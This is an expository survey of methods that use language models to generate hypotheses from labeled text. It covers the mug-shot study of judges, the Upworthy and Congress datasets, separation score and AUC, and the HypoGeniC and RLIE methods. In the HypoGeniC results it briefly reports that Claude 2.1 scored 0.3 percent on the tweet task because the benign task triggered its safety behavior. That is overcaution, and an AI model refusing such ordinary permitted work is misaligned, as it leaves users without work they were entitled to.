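# Generating natural-language hypotheses from labeled data with language models

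## The task, the data and the basic measures

Hypothesis generation from labeled text is a task in machine learning and computational social science. It starts with a collection of texts, each paired with a recorded outcome called the label. For example, the text might be a headline and the label whether readers clicked on it, or a speech and the speaker's party, or a restaurant review and its star rating. The output is a short list of plain-language statements, each linking some property of a text to a higher or lower label. A typical statement is "Headlines that ask the reader a question get fewer clicks." In 2024 and 2025, several research groups published methods that use a large language model to write these statements. Some of the methods give the model a sample of labeled texts, prompt it for hypotheses and have it revise them where they fail. Others first extract numerical features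 from the texts with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, and use the language model only to name the features that predict the label.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, write the input as a set of pairs S = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where x is a text and y its label, and the output as a set of hypotheses H = {h₁, …, hₘ} about how x and y are related. The number m is small. Zhou and colleagues keep 3 or 20 hypotheses in their experiments, and Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, ask for 20 on each of their real datasets. The task is hard because the hypotheses have to predict the label on texts that weren't used to produce them. To check this, an annotator, either a person or a language model, reads each new text and decides whether it has the property the hypothesis names. Movva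 and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the annotator.

A classifier trained on the same pairs would be enough for someone who only wanted good predictions. Zhou and colleagues fine-tune two language models, RoBERTa and Llama-2-7B, for this purpose, but they treat them as opaque baselines and say that accuracy is not their goal. A fine-tuned network gives a prediction for every new headline but nothing that an editor could apply to another website. A hypothesis written as a sentence can be applied to new settings. For example, if the claim is that skin color affects whether judges jail people, researchers can ask whether it also affects whom the police stop, and whether the effect weakens at night, when skin color is harder to see.

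The task also differs from having a language model propose research ideas from published papers, which often goes by the same name. In *From Reasoning to Learning*, a survey of the wider field, He and Chen (2025) describe one such system, MOOSE-Chem. Experts split 51 chemistry papers from 2024 into background, inspiration and hypothesis; the system then retrieves relevant passages, drafts hypotheses and scores them for originality. Labeled data can show that a hypothesis is wrong, but this procedure has no labels to test the drafts against. He and Chen also criticize the usual criteria in such work, including novelty and creativity, as subjective.

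### Judges and mug shots

The argument for treating hypothesis generation as research in its own right came from economics. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan observe that scientists test hypotheses with data, statistics and formal models, but arrive at them by intuition, before what counts as the real work begins. They think this can change because algorithms now find patterns in images and text, and much human behavior leaves a machine-readable record. Because these algorithms are black boxes, they used a predictive model to find the pattern and had people name it.

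Ludwig and Mullainathan tested their method on the decisions of judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide shortly after an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant flees or commits another offense. Ludwig and Mullainathan assembled 51,751 cases from 2017 to early 2020 and trained a neural network on 22,696 of them to predict the decision from the pixels of the mug shot alone. The network reached an AUC of 0.625, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model that also had the charge, prior record, age and gender reached 0.780. The mug shot alone therefore achieves 0.125 of the fuller model's 0.280 improvement over guessing, or about 45 percent. Measured by R², the share of variance explained, the figure is about 27 percent.

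The researchers tested whether the network had merely rediscovered that judges respond to race, gender or an untrustworthy look. They collected ratings of skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, and paid people to guess from pairs of photos which defendant the judge had jailed. The guessers were right 51.4 percent of the time. All of these factors together left most of what the network had picked up unexplained. They accounted for 22 percent of the variation in its predictions, and adding them to a regression of the judges' actual decisions lowered the coefficient on the network's prediction only from 0.70 to 0.62.

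Two real mug shots differ in hundreds of ways, nearly all irrelevant. To identify the feature behind the network's predictions, the researchers therefore used an image generator trained on mug shots to make pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible except in their predicted chance of detention. Each of 54 participants saw 50 pairs and guessed which face carried the higher risk. They learned after each guess whether they were right, and earned money for correct answers. Accuracy started close to chance and reached 67 percent after 30 pairs. When participants were asked to describe the difference in their own words, nearly 40 percent named how well-groomed the person looked. A separate group then rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, and about 22 percent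 of the comments then concerned a wide or heavy face.

The researchers deliberately left the naming to strangers. A researcher who gets an idea from such pictures cannot tell whether it came from the procedure or from their own imagination, as with an inkblot test, but agreement among strangers is evidence that it came at least partly from the procedure. The researchers also left 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the paper, and the main findings held up in those cases.

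Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming and by 7 points for heavy faces, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. However, the two properties together explain only 0.6 percent of the variance in decisions, and all the measured variables, excluding the network's own prediction, explain about 2 percent. When asked what judges base their decisions on, 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society mentioned nothing about appearance except race. After looking at photos, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. These answers suggest that the two properties are novel, though the sample is small.

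This division of labor is easier with text. Nobody has to build a face generator, and a language model can do the naming that took dozens of paid participants in Ludwig and Mullainathan's study. They acknowledge a limit that also applies to text. Because the last step is putting a discovery into words, the procedure cannot produce a concept that nobody has words for yet. Their four requirements for a hypothesis also apply: it should be new, testable, understandable to people and correlated with the outcome in the data.

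### What word counts and topic models offered

Social scientists were comparing groups of texts long before language models could write. The simplest method is to count how often each word or short phrase occurs in two groups and rank the phrases by how unevenly they are spread. Movva and colleagues cite the Fightin' Words method of 2009 as a standard version. Topic models instead use groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. The classic one, latent Dirichlet allocation, dates from 2003. A newer one, BERTopic, clusters embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent texts, with similar lists for texts about similar things. The OpenAI model that Movva and colleagues use produces 1,536 numbers per text. With either approach, the researcher can then check which phrases or topics go with the label, but someone still has to interpret the resulting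 list of words or documents. For example, an economics study of Congressional speech found that "oil companies" is a Democratic phrase. Someone who knows the politics has to work out from this whether Democrats were attacking oil companies or defending them. The matching hypothesis from Movva and colleagues, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", states the position directly. However, anyone can repeat a phrase count exactly, while the accuracy of a count of speeches that criticize oil companies depends on the annotator.

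### The recurring datasets

Five datasets appear repeatedly in this literature. The sizes below for hotel reviews and tweets come from Zhou and colleagues, and the rest come from Movva and colleagues.

| Dataset | One example | Label | Training / validation / held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines | two headlines for the same article | which one had the higher click rate | 8,800 / 1,000 / 4,400 |
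| Hotel reviews | one review of a Chicago hotel | genuine or fictitious (800 of each) | 200 / none / 300 |
| Tweets | two tweets by one author on one topic | which one got more retweets | 200 / none / 300 |
| Congress speeches, 2005–07 | an excerpt of up to ten sentences | Republican or Democrat | 114,000 / 16,000 / 12,000 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | one review | one to five stars | 200,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 |

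The first decision in preparing such data is whether each example should be one text or two. A famous author's tweets get retweeted whatever they say, so a method that looked at single tweets would mostly learn about fame and subject matter. The tweet data controls for both by using 13,174 pairs of tweets, each pair by the same author on the same topic. The Upworthy pairs similarly compare headlines for the same article. Speeches and reviews come singly, so hypotheses about them can reflect the topic, the year or the kind of restaurant.

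Upworthy's second advantage is that the site ran experiments, showing each visitor one of several versions at random and recording the clicks. Differences among readers therefore even out between versions. This is not true of tweets, because the followers online at noon may not be those online at midnight. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that each version combined a headline with an image, and that the public archive gives only an identifier for the image. Where the images also differed, they may explain the difference in clicks. Movva and colleagues dropped some 28,000 rows from a period that the archive's curators had flagged as faulty. Judging by the totals, the 150,816 headlines that Zhou and colleagues report seem to include those rows. Both groups keep only the best and the worst version from each experiment, which gives clear contrasts but discards the versions in between.

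The star ratings raise a different problem, because predicting them is close to sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a text is positive or negative. Zhou and colleagues ruled out sentiment analysis because they wanted tasks whose answers a language model would not know beforehand. Hotel reviews meet that condition well, since people tell genuine from fictitious ones at about chance. Yelp ratings meet it poorly because the same person writes the review and awards the stars. A hypothesis such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" predicts the label very well, but a restaurant owner learns nothing from it.

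The labeled data have to be split. Held-out data are labeled texts used only to test hypotheses, not to generate them. Ludwig and Mullainathan use a simple model to show why they are necessary. Suppose every case has k yes-or-no properties, all combinations are equally common, and only one property affects the outcome. Two random cases with different outcomes will differ on about k/2 properties, so with twenty properties a person comparing them has around ten candidate explanations, only one of which is true. Comparing more cases rules out some of the false explanations, but not all of them. A third portion, the validation data, is used to choose settings before the final test, so that the held-out data remain unused until then.

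Detecting smaller differences requires holding out more texts. An accuracy of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way with 300 test examples, and about 1.4 points with 4,400. Movva and colleagues say they set aside the large held-out portion of headlines because effects on clicks are small.

A random split can put copies of the same text in both the training data and the held-out data. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in more than one experiment. If one of those experiments is in the training data and another is in the held-out data, a quirk of that headline can look like a general pattern, because the same text is used both to find the pattern and to confirm it. Keeping each experiment whole when splitting does not fully prevent this, since the duplicates are in different experiments. Movva and colleagues therefore made sure that no identical headline appears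 in both parts, and they urge others to do the same. They also kept all excerpts of a speech in the same part, and held out only one excerpt per speech so that long speeches would not dominate the test. Ludwig and Mullainathan had earlier dealt with a similar problem. Many people in their data were arrested more than once, so they split the data by person rather than by arrest.

### Separation score and AUC

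Two numbers recur as measures of how well a hypothesis predicts. The separation score is the mean label among texts that have the property minus the mean label among texts that do not:

S = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

Y is the label and Z is the annotator's verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. An example uses eight invented headlines, labeled 1 if they won their experiment, and the hypothesis that asking the reader a question reduces clicks.

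| Headline | Asks the reader a question (Z) | Won (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| She Opened the Letter and Sat Down on the Floor | 0 | 1 |
| Would You Eat Lunch at This School? | 1 | 0 |
| A Town Planted 400 Trees in One Weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Can You Guess What This Teacher Does After the Bell? | 1 | 1 |
| The Moment a Bus Driver Stopped All the Traffic | 0 | 1 |
| Do You Know Where Your Phone Was Made? | 1 | 0 |
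| He Wore the Same Suit for a Year and Nobody Noticed | 0 | 1 |
| Is Your City Ready for the Next Flood? | 1 | 0 |

One of the four questions won, so their mean is 0.25, while three of the four other headlines won, so theirs is 0.75. The separation score is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50, and the minus sign means that questions won less often. Real scores are much closer to zero. Movva and colleagues found a score of −0.12 for "asks a question directly to the reader" on the held-out headlines.

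AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the predictor is the absence of a question. Four winners and four losers make 16 pairs. The winner ranks higher in 9, the loser ranks higher in 1, and 6 are ties, so the AUC is (9 + 3) / 16 = 0.75.

The two measures can disagree, because the separation score ignores how common the property is. When half the labels are positive, a yes-or-no property that a share q of the texts possess has

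AUC = 0.5 + 2 · |S| · q(1 − q)

In the example q is one half, and the formula gives 0.75 again. Two of the hypotheses that Movva and colleagues report for Congress show how q affects the AUC. Speeches containing "I ask unanimous consent" lean Republican with a separation of 0.30, and speeches that criticize government policies or actions lean Democratic with a separation of −0.29, but the AUCs are 0.53 and 0.63. Since the two parties are nearly balanced in this dataset, we can solve for q and find that the phrase occurs in roughly one excerpt in twenty and the criticism in roughly a third. A rare property can separate the parties sharply where it occurs and still be of little help in classifying a randomly chosen speech.

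AUC can also measure how well a whole set of hypotheses predicts the label, by fitting a single regression to all the annotations and scoring its predictions. AUC needs a label with two values, so the usual measure for star ratings is R². In this field, a result can be valuable even if its AUC is low. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that programs for telling dogs from cats can score around 0.99, while their own striking result about faces is based on an AUC of 0.625.

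### Prediction and cause

Neither number shows that the property causes the label. Ludwig and Mullainathan require only that a generated hypothesis correlate with the outcome, and leave causation to later tests. They ran one such test, in which participants played the judge and saw mug shots randomly altered to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. Participants more often chose to jail people who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this result suggestive, which seems right because the participants were not judges.

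Even Upworthy's experiments do not show whether the feature named in a hypothesis causes the difference in clicks. The site assigned headlines to readers at random, so a difference in clicks is an effect of the version shown, but it did not randomize which headlines were phrased as questions. Those headlines may also be vaguer or appear more often on dull subjects, and any of these traits could put readers off. The speeches did not come from an experiment at all, and a true pattern in them can mislead. For example, "I ask unanimous consent" was associated with Republicans, who held the majority in both chambers from 2005 to 2007. The phrase is a formula for moving business along on the floor of Congress, which is largely the majority's job, so under a Democratic majority it would probably have been associated with Democrats.

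## Proposing hypotheses from samples and refining them on errors

The most direct way to get hypotheses from labeled texts is to show a language model a few texts from each group and ask how the groups differ. Some of the answers will be wrong because such a small sample may not be typical of its group, so a second step checks each answer on many more texts.

### Proposing once and re-ranking

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built such a system around OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which left room for five texts from each group. The prompt listed the ten texts and ended with an unfinished sentence comparing group 1 with group 0. GPT-3 tended to complete it with two claims, for example that one group is more positive while the other is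 ungrammatical. Because the checking step handles one claim at a time, the researchers prevented GPT-3 from generating words such as "group" and ended the completion at the first comma or period.

They did not pick all of the ten texts in each prompt at random, since two groups usually overlap and a random sample may contain texts that show no difference. For some of the prompts, they trained a classifier to tell the groups apart and used the texts it classified most confidently. They drew 30 different samples and generated two completions for each, which gave 60 candidate hypotheses.

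To check the candidates they used a question-answering model, UnifiedQA, as the annotator. It read one text from each group and answered whether the text from group 1 was, say, more positive. It then answered the same question with the texts swapped. The score for a pair is

½ · (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

where s is the hypothesis, x₁ and x₀ are the texts from groups 1 and 0, and V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". An annotator that answers "yes" both times gives the pair a score of one half, so a bias toward "yes" doesn't help a hypothesis. The system averaged this score over 400 random pairs and returned the five best candidates. For a property that a text either has or lacks, and an annotator that makes no mistakes, the average equals the AUC.

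The test consisted of 54 classification tasks for which people had written a description of the positive class, such as "is about sports". The researchers rated the system's descriptions without knowing which version had produced them. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with no verifier gave a matching or close description among its top five in 4 tasks, or 7 percent. Using the verifier to re-rank the descriptions raised this to 17 tasks. Fine-tuning the proposer on 302 hypotheses, each paired with texts that GPT-3 had written to fit it and crowdworkers had checked, raised it to 33. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 41, or 76 percent. A control that could only repeat the 302 training hypotheses matched only 10, so the fine-tuned model had not simply memorized a list of likely answers.

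Most of these tasks have a sharp difference between the classes, and recovering a known definition is easier than finding something nobody has written down. Still, some of the system's descriptions were better than the human ones. Several research groups had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries, which is where the dataset's creators had found them. On a set of spam messages, it reported that spam has more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then took ten of their own work messages containing links and gave them to a classifier trained on that dataset. It marked all ten as spam, but none after the links were removed. Both hypotheses are true of the data, but they describe how the datasets were assembled, so a researcher studying subjectivity or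 spam itself would have to set them aside.

In the follow-up paper, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add the user's goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, to the prompt. They judge the output on relevance as well as truth, because a true hypothesis can be useless. For example, if one group of essays got high marks and the other low marks, "achieves higher scores" separates them perfectly but only repeats the label.

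They measure truth by what they call validity:

V(h) = E_A[T(h, x)] − E_B[T(h, x)]

T(h, x) is the annotator's certainty, from 0 to 1, that hypothesis h holds for text x, and the two averages are over groups A and B. Validity compares how common the property is in each group, while the separation score compares the labels of texts with and without it. For a yes-or-no property, the AUC is 0.5 + V/2, so both validity and AUC are always low when the property is rare.

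The system generates 60 candidates from different samples and scores them with Flan-T5, a Google model that the researchers fine-tuned on crowdworkers' judgments. It drops every candidate whose difference between the two groups has a p-value above 0.001, then repeats the process for the other group, for a total of 120 tests per problem. If all the candidates were false, about 0.12 per problem would pass by chance, or about 80 across the 675 problems in the researchers' collection. The strict threshold protects against an unlucky choice of texts but not against consistent errors in Flan-T5's scoring, so the researchers held out half of each group's texts and had people judge a sample of the hypotheses on them.

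To test whether stating the goal helps, they made 300 artificial problems with two planted differences. For example, one group of texts might be mostly about sports and all in English, and the other mostly about art and all in French. If the goal is to find differences in topic, the language difference is a distraction that is easier to notice than the right answer. With the goal in the prompt, the system found the right difference 12 percent more often. On the real problems, it proposed relevant candidates 31 percent more often.

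However, both systems are still limited by the small number of texts in a prompt. Suppose a property occurs in 40 percent of winning headlines and 25 percent of losing ones, which would be a large effect for this kind of data. In a sample of five winners and five losers, the property will be at least as common among the losers about 43 percent of the time. Drawing many samples helps, and the verifier can discard false candidates, but it can't add a true one that no sample suggested. Newer models can read far more text at once, though Zhou and colleagues doubt that a model uses many examples in a single long prompt effectively.

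### Feeding the errors back

A system can also tell the model where a hypothesis failed and ask for a better one. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on puzzles with exact answers. In one kind of puzzle, the model is given eight lists of numbers, each with the list it turns into, and has to state the rule. GPT-4 writes up to five candidate rules. A program applies each rule to the same eight examples and counts how many it gets right. GPT-4 then receives the examples that the best rule got wrong, along with the correct output and the rule's output, and writes new candidates. The loop stops when a rule fits every example, or after three rounds.

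Sampling more candidate rules and refining them over several rounds both helped. One candidate rule per puzzle, written in one round, solved 42.4 percent of the 250 list puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the rule got all eight unseen examples right. Five candidates in one round solved 52.4 percent, one candidate refined over three rounds solved 52.8 percent, and five candidates over three rounds solved 61.2 percent.

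In these runs, a computer program applied the rules. When Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to apply its own rules instead, it often made mistakes. On MiniSCAN, a set of puzzles about translating nonsense words into sequences of colors, the share of puzzles fully solved fell from 85 percent to zero, and the share of individual answers that were correct fell from 93.3 to 67.6 percent. On the list puzzles, the share solved fell from 61.2 to 50 percent. Neither asking GPT-4 to reason step by step nor taking a majority vote over five answers closed the gap.

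This matters for hypotheses about texts because no program can decide whether a headline is relatable, so a language model has to. If the model applies a good hypothesis badly, the hypothesis will look bad. The gap may be smaller for texts than for MiniSCAN, whose rules require long chains of exact steps, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

The loop also works poorly on noisy data. When Qiu and colleagues corrupted one of the eight list examples, the share of puzzles solved fell from 35.6 to 15.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 36 to 13.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude 2. GPT-4, tested with a single candidate and no refinement, had a smaller drop with one bad example, but its share fell from 42.4 to 12.4 percent when half the examples were bad. Refinement often consisted of adding an exception, as when the rule "remove the value 2" became "remove 6 if the list contains it, and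 otherwise remove 2." Such exceptions are merely clumsy on clean puzzles, but in data on clicks or retweets, no rule fits every example, so a loop that tries to repair every error will keep adding exceptions to fit chance variation.

### A bank of competing hypotheses

HypoGeniC, the method of Zhou and colleagues, suits noisy data better because it doesn't look for one rule that is always right. It keeps a limited set of hypotheses, the hypothesis bank, and scores each of them on how often it predicts the label. The procedure has five steps:

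1. The language model reads ten labeled examples and writes the initial hypotheses.
2. For each further training example, the program selects the k hypotheses with the highest scores, and the model predicts the label with each of them separately.
3. The program updates the scores of the hypotheses it has just tested.
4. If enough of the hypotheses were wrong, the example goes into a pool of wrong examples.
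5. When the pool holds ten examples, the model writes new hypotheses from them. The program empties the pool and keeps the highest-scoring hypotheses, old or new, up to the size of the bank.

With a bank of 3 hypotheses, the program tests 2 on each example and the model writes 1 new one at each update. With a bank of 20, the program tests 10 and the model writes 5. The fourth step requires more failures as training goes on, so updates become less frequent.

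The score, which Zhou and colleagues call the reward, is

r = (correct predictions) / n + α · √(log t / n)

Here n is the number of examples on which the program has tested the hypothesis, t is the number of training examples so far, and α is a constant set to 0.5. The formula comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far never finds out about the others. The second term therefore adds a bonus that is large for a hypothesis tested on few examples and shrinks as the hypothesis is tested on more.

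In an invented case with t = 100, one hypothesis has been right on 28 of 40 examples, and its reward is 0.70 + 0.5 · √(4.61/40) = 0.87. Another has been right on 3 of 5, but its reward is 0.60 + 0.5 · √(4.61/5) = 1.08, so the program tries it next. If it is right on 21 of the following 35 examples, its accuracy is still 0.60, but its bonus shrinks, and its reward at t = 135 is 0.78. The first hypothesis, if it hasn't been tried in the meantime, now has a reward of 0.88 and ranks higher.

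A new hypothesis gets its first score from the pool of wrong examples and the ten initial examples. This gives it up to 20 trials, but half of them are on the texts the model used to write it, so its early accuracy will tend to be too high.

When the labels are noisy, the pool can suggest the opposite of a true hypothesis. Suppose questions do reduce clicks and the bank already contains this hypothesis. It gets wrong the pairs in which the question won, and these collect in the pool. A model prompted with only the pool could well generate the hypothesis that questions increase clicks. Later examples should expose the mistake, but with only 200 training examples, there may not be many left.

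Zhou and colleagues give four ways of using the finished bank to predict the label of a new text:

- The model uses the hypothesis with the highest training accuracy for every text.
- The model decides which of the top hypotheses are relevant to the text and makes a prediction with each. Every prediction counts in proportion to the hypothesis's training accuracy. If a hypothesis with an accuracy of 0.70 favors the first headline and two with 0.62 and 0.60 favor the second, the second wins by 1.22 to 0.70.
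- The prompt lists several hypotheses, each with training examples that it got right. The model picks the hypothesis whose examples most resemble the new text and makes its prediction in the same answer.
- The model picks a hypothesis in the same way, but makes the prediction in a separate prompt that no longer contains the training examples.

For the last two, the program first removes near-duplicates from the bank. It treats two hypotheses as similar if they correctly predicted mostly the same training examples, which catches paraphrases without comparing their wording.

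### What the experiments with HypoGeniC found

Zhou and colleagues ran HypoGeniC with three models released in 2023: Anthropic's Claude 2.1, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral's open model Mixtral. They varied the number of training examples from 10 to the full 200. They first checked the method on a made-up task, in which the model had to predict from a description of a customer which of six shoe colors the customer would buy. The answer was always the color of the customer's shirt. All three models found this rule, but Mixtral scored 98 percent rather than 100 because it sometimes recommended a different color for variety.

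The table shows percent accuracy on the real datasets. "Few-shot" means the model saw three labeled examples and no hypotheses, and "no updates" means it used the best of its initial hypotheses.

| Model | Method | Hotel reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Few-shot | 51.0 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| | No updates | 70.3 | 57.3 | 59.0 |
| | HypoGeniC | 75.3 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Mixtral | Few-shot | 56.3 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
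| | No updates | 60.3 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| | HypoGeniC | 68.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Few-shot | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| | No updates | 56.0 | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| | HypoGeniC | 60.7 | 63.7 | 61.0 |

On average, HypoGeniC beats few-shot prompting by 13.9 points on reviews, 3.3 on headlines and 24.9 on tweets. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's few-shot score of 0.3 percent inflates the average for tweets. The task had triggered Claude's safety behavior, so that score has little to do with its ability to predict retweets. Without Claude, the gain on tweets is 6.5 points.

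Updating the bank adds 5.8 points on reviews, 8.1 on headlines and 7 on tweets, averaged over the three models. The gain on reviews is similar for all three. Most of the gain on headlines and tweets comes from GPT-3.5, which scored below chance (50 percent) without updates. Zhou and colleagues explain that the version without updates fails with GPT-3.5 because the training examples don't fit in its prompt. For the other two models, updating adds only 2.3 points on headlines and 2.5 on tweets.

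Differences of this size are within sampling error. With 300 test examples, the margin of error is 5.5 points for a single accuracy and nearly 8 points for the difference between two accuracies if their errors are independent. Comparing predictions example by example on the same test set could be more precise, but Zhou and colleagues give only a margin for each accuracy. They report that HypoGeniC is significantly better than few-shot prompting for Claude and Mixtral on reviews and tweets, which includes the case where Claude refused. No difference on headlines is significant at the 95 percent level.

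The accuracies are also too high, because each is the best over all settings. Two bank sizes, five training-set sizes and four ways of predicting give up to 40 combinations, and the table reports the one that did best on the test examples. If all 40 had a true accuracy of 57 percent and independent errors, the best would average about 63 percent. The real inflation must be smaller, since all the settings share the same test examples, but another of the paper's experiments suggests that it still matters. That experiment uses 200 training examples and only the single best hypothesis, so only the bank size is chosen. Its accuracy on headlines is 57.7 percent for Claude, 57.7 for Mixtral and 58.7 for GPT-3.5, which is below few-shot prompting for Claude and GPT-3.5.

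HypoGeniC also beat the two networks fine-tuned on 200 examples on headlines and tweets, but those networks had learned nothing and scored between 49 and 51 percent. With 1,000 examples, RoBERTa reached 60 percent on headlines and 62 on tweets, close to HypoGeniC's best. On hotel reviews, both networks were well ahead of HypoGeniC with 200 examples, at 84 and 88.7 percent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many of the fictitious reviews can be recognized by single words, which a network learns more easily than a language model expresses them in a sentence.

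They put more weight on whether a hypothesis still works when another model applies it. On the whole it does, which they note is somewhat at odds with Qiu and colleagues' finding that models misapply rules. On the hotel reviews, though, accuracy depends more on the model that applies the hypotheses than on the model that wrote them. With Claude applying them, accuracy is between 67.3 and 75.3 percent, whichever model wrote them. With Mixtral it is between 61.3 and 65 percent, and with GPT-3.5 between 56.7 and 60.7 percent. The highest accuracy, 75.3 percent, came from hypotheses that GPT-3.5 wrote and Claude applied, but GPT-3.5 reached only 57.3 percent when it applied the same hypotheses. Low accuracy may therefore be due to the model applying the hypotheses, as Qiu and colleagues' results would suggest.

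The hypotheses remained accurate on reviews from four cities and other websites. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points for each of the three models when they used the single best hypothesis, while the fine-tuned networks lost 10 or 11 points. This is good evidence that the hypotheses describe something more general than Chicago hotels. Even after its drop, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B was ahead, at 78.7 percent against 74.7 for the best version of HypoGeniC. The only prediction method that got worse for all three models puts training examples and the final question in the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues think the Chicago reviews in the prompt misled the models.

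If someone picks, after the fact, whichever hypothesis in the bank gives the right answer for each text, accuracy reaches 88.6 percent on reviews, 84.1 on headlines and 88 on tweets. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of high quality, but a bank of worthless hypotheses would do about as well, because three coin tosses include at least one correct answer 87.5 percent of the time.

A deeper problem is that HypoGeniC's accuracy may partly reflect what the model already knew. The model receives a hypothesis and predicts which headline will get more clicks, so it can rely on its own idea of what people click on. Claude was right on 59 percent of headline pairs with neither examples nor hypotheses, so an accuracy of 61 percent with a hypothesis doesn't show that the hypothesis contributed much. In Zhong and colleagues' systems, the annotator only decides whether a text has a property. A stricter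 test would have the model do the same and use a formula to predict the winning headline from its answers.

### Learning how much each hypothesis should count

*RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the final prediction by combining the hypotheses with logistic regression, a standard statistical model that estimates how much each one adds once the others are taken into account. HypoGeniC tests its hypotheses one at a time without accounting for overlap, so if two of them are near-paraphrases, a vote counts the same evidence twice.

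The language model reads 20 training examples and writes five hypotheses, which Yang and colleagues call rules. It then applies each hypothesis to every training text and returns +1 if the hypothesis predicts the positive label, −1 if it predicts the negative one, and 0 if it doesn't apply. The program drops any hypothesis that applies to fewer than 20 percent of the texts. For the rest, it fits

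P(y = 1) = σ(b + β₁z₁ + … + βₘzₘ)

where the z's are the model's verdicts, the β's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The fit includes a penalty that can push the weight of a useless hypothesis to exactly zero.

The program next finds the 20 training texts on which the predicted probability was furthest from the true label. It gives these texts and the current hypotheses to the language model, which revises the hypotheses or writes new ones. If the set grows beyond ten, the program keeps the ten that do best on the validation data and fits the weights again. It stops after three rounds without improvement, or after 20 rounds total. Unlike the examples in HypoGeniC's pool, these hard examples are errors of the whole set, so a text isn't included if one hypothesis fails on it but the others make up for it.

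Yang and colleagues compared RLIE with HypoGeniC and with Qiu and colleagues' single-rule loop, running all three on DeepSeek-V3.2, a much newer model. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over three runs. In the "no rules" column, the model predicted the label from only a description of the task.

| Task | No rules | Single-rule loop | HypoGeniC | RLIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine or fictitious hotel review | 53.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
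| Signs of stress in Reddit posts | 64.7 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| Headline with more clicks | 61.2 | 62.0 | 59.9 | 67.0 |
| Highly cited paper or not | 62.5 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 64.6 |
| Text by a person or a language model | 82.4 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 90.7 |
| Tweet with more retweets | 63.5 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 65.7 |

RLIE scores highest on all six tasks, but its lead over HypoGeniC is less than 2 points on reviews and stress. On headlines, citations and tweets, HypoGeniC does worse than the same model with no hypotheses (the "no rules" column). RLIE improves on that bare model by only about 2 points on citations and tweets, so on those two tasks the model can reach most of the accuracy with what it knew before it saw any data. On reviews and stress, all three methods improve on the bare model by more than 10 points.

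RLIE doesn't fully avoid the problem with HypoGeniC's prompt, because the model's own expectations can still affect each verdict. For tweets, the model has to judge which tweet will get more retweets according to the hypothesis, or that the hypothesis doesn't apply. The regression controls only how these verdicts are combined.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the language model could combine the hypotheses itself. They gave it the finished hypotheses alone, the hypotheses with their weights, or both of these plus the regression's answer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the regression alone averaged 73.5 percent over the six tasks. The model averaged 70.8 percent with the hypotheses alone and 68.6 percent with the weights added. Even with the regression's answer in the prompt, it averaged only 71.7 percent, so it replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. The largest loss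 was on citations, where accuracy fell from 64.6 to 57.3 percent.

Across three language models, six tasks and three kinds of prompt, the prompted model beat the regression in only 3 of 54 cases, by at most 1.2 points. The largest gap, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next on headlines, is uncertain because Yang and colleagues report the regression's accuracy there as 62.9 percent in one table and 61.1 percent in another.

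The regression's probabilities were also more reliable than the prompted model's on every task except distinguishing human-written from machine-written text. Yang and colleagues measured the average gap between a prediction's confidence and how often predictions with that confidence were right. On tweets, the gap was 0.12 for the regression and 0.48 for the prompted model, whose wrong predictions often had confidence close to 100%.

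The weights also show that a set of hypotheses may contain little useful information. In Yang and colleagues' headline example, RLIE ended with three hypotheses, weighted 0.039 for surprising outcomes, 0.005 for relatable scenarios, and zero for urgency. Setting the constant b aside, the hypothesis about relatable scenarios can decide a prediction only when the one about surprise doesn't apply, and when both favor the same headline, the predicted probability is only 51 percent. Nearly all of this set's predictions therefore depend on the surprise hypothesis and how the language model interprets it.

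## Learning sparse features and selecting those that predict the label

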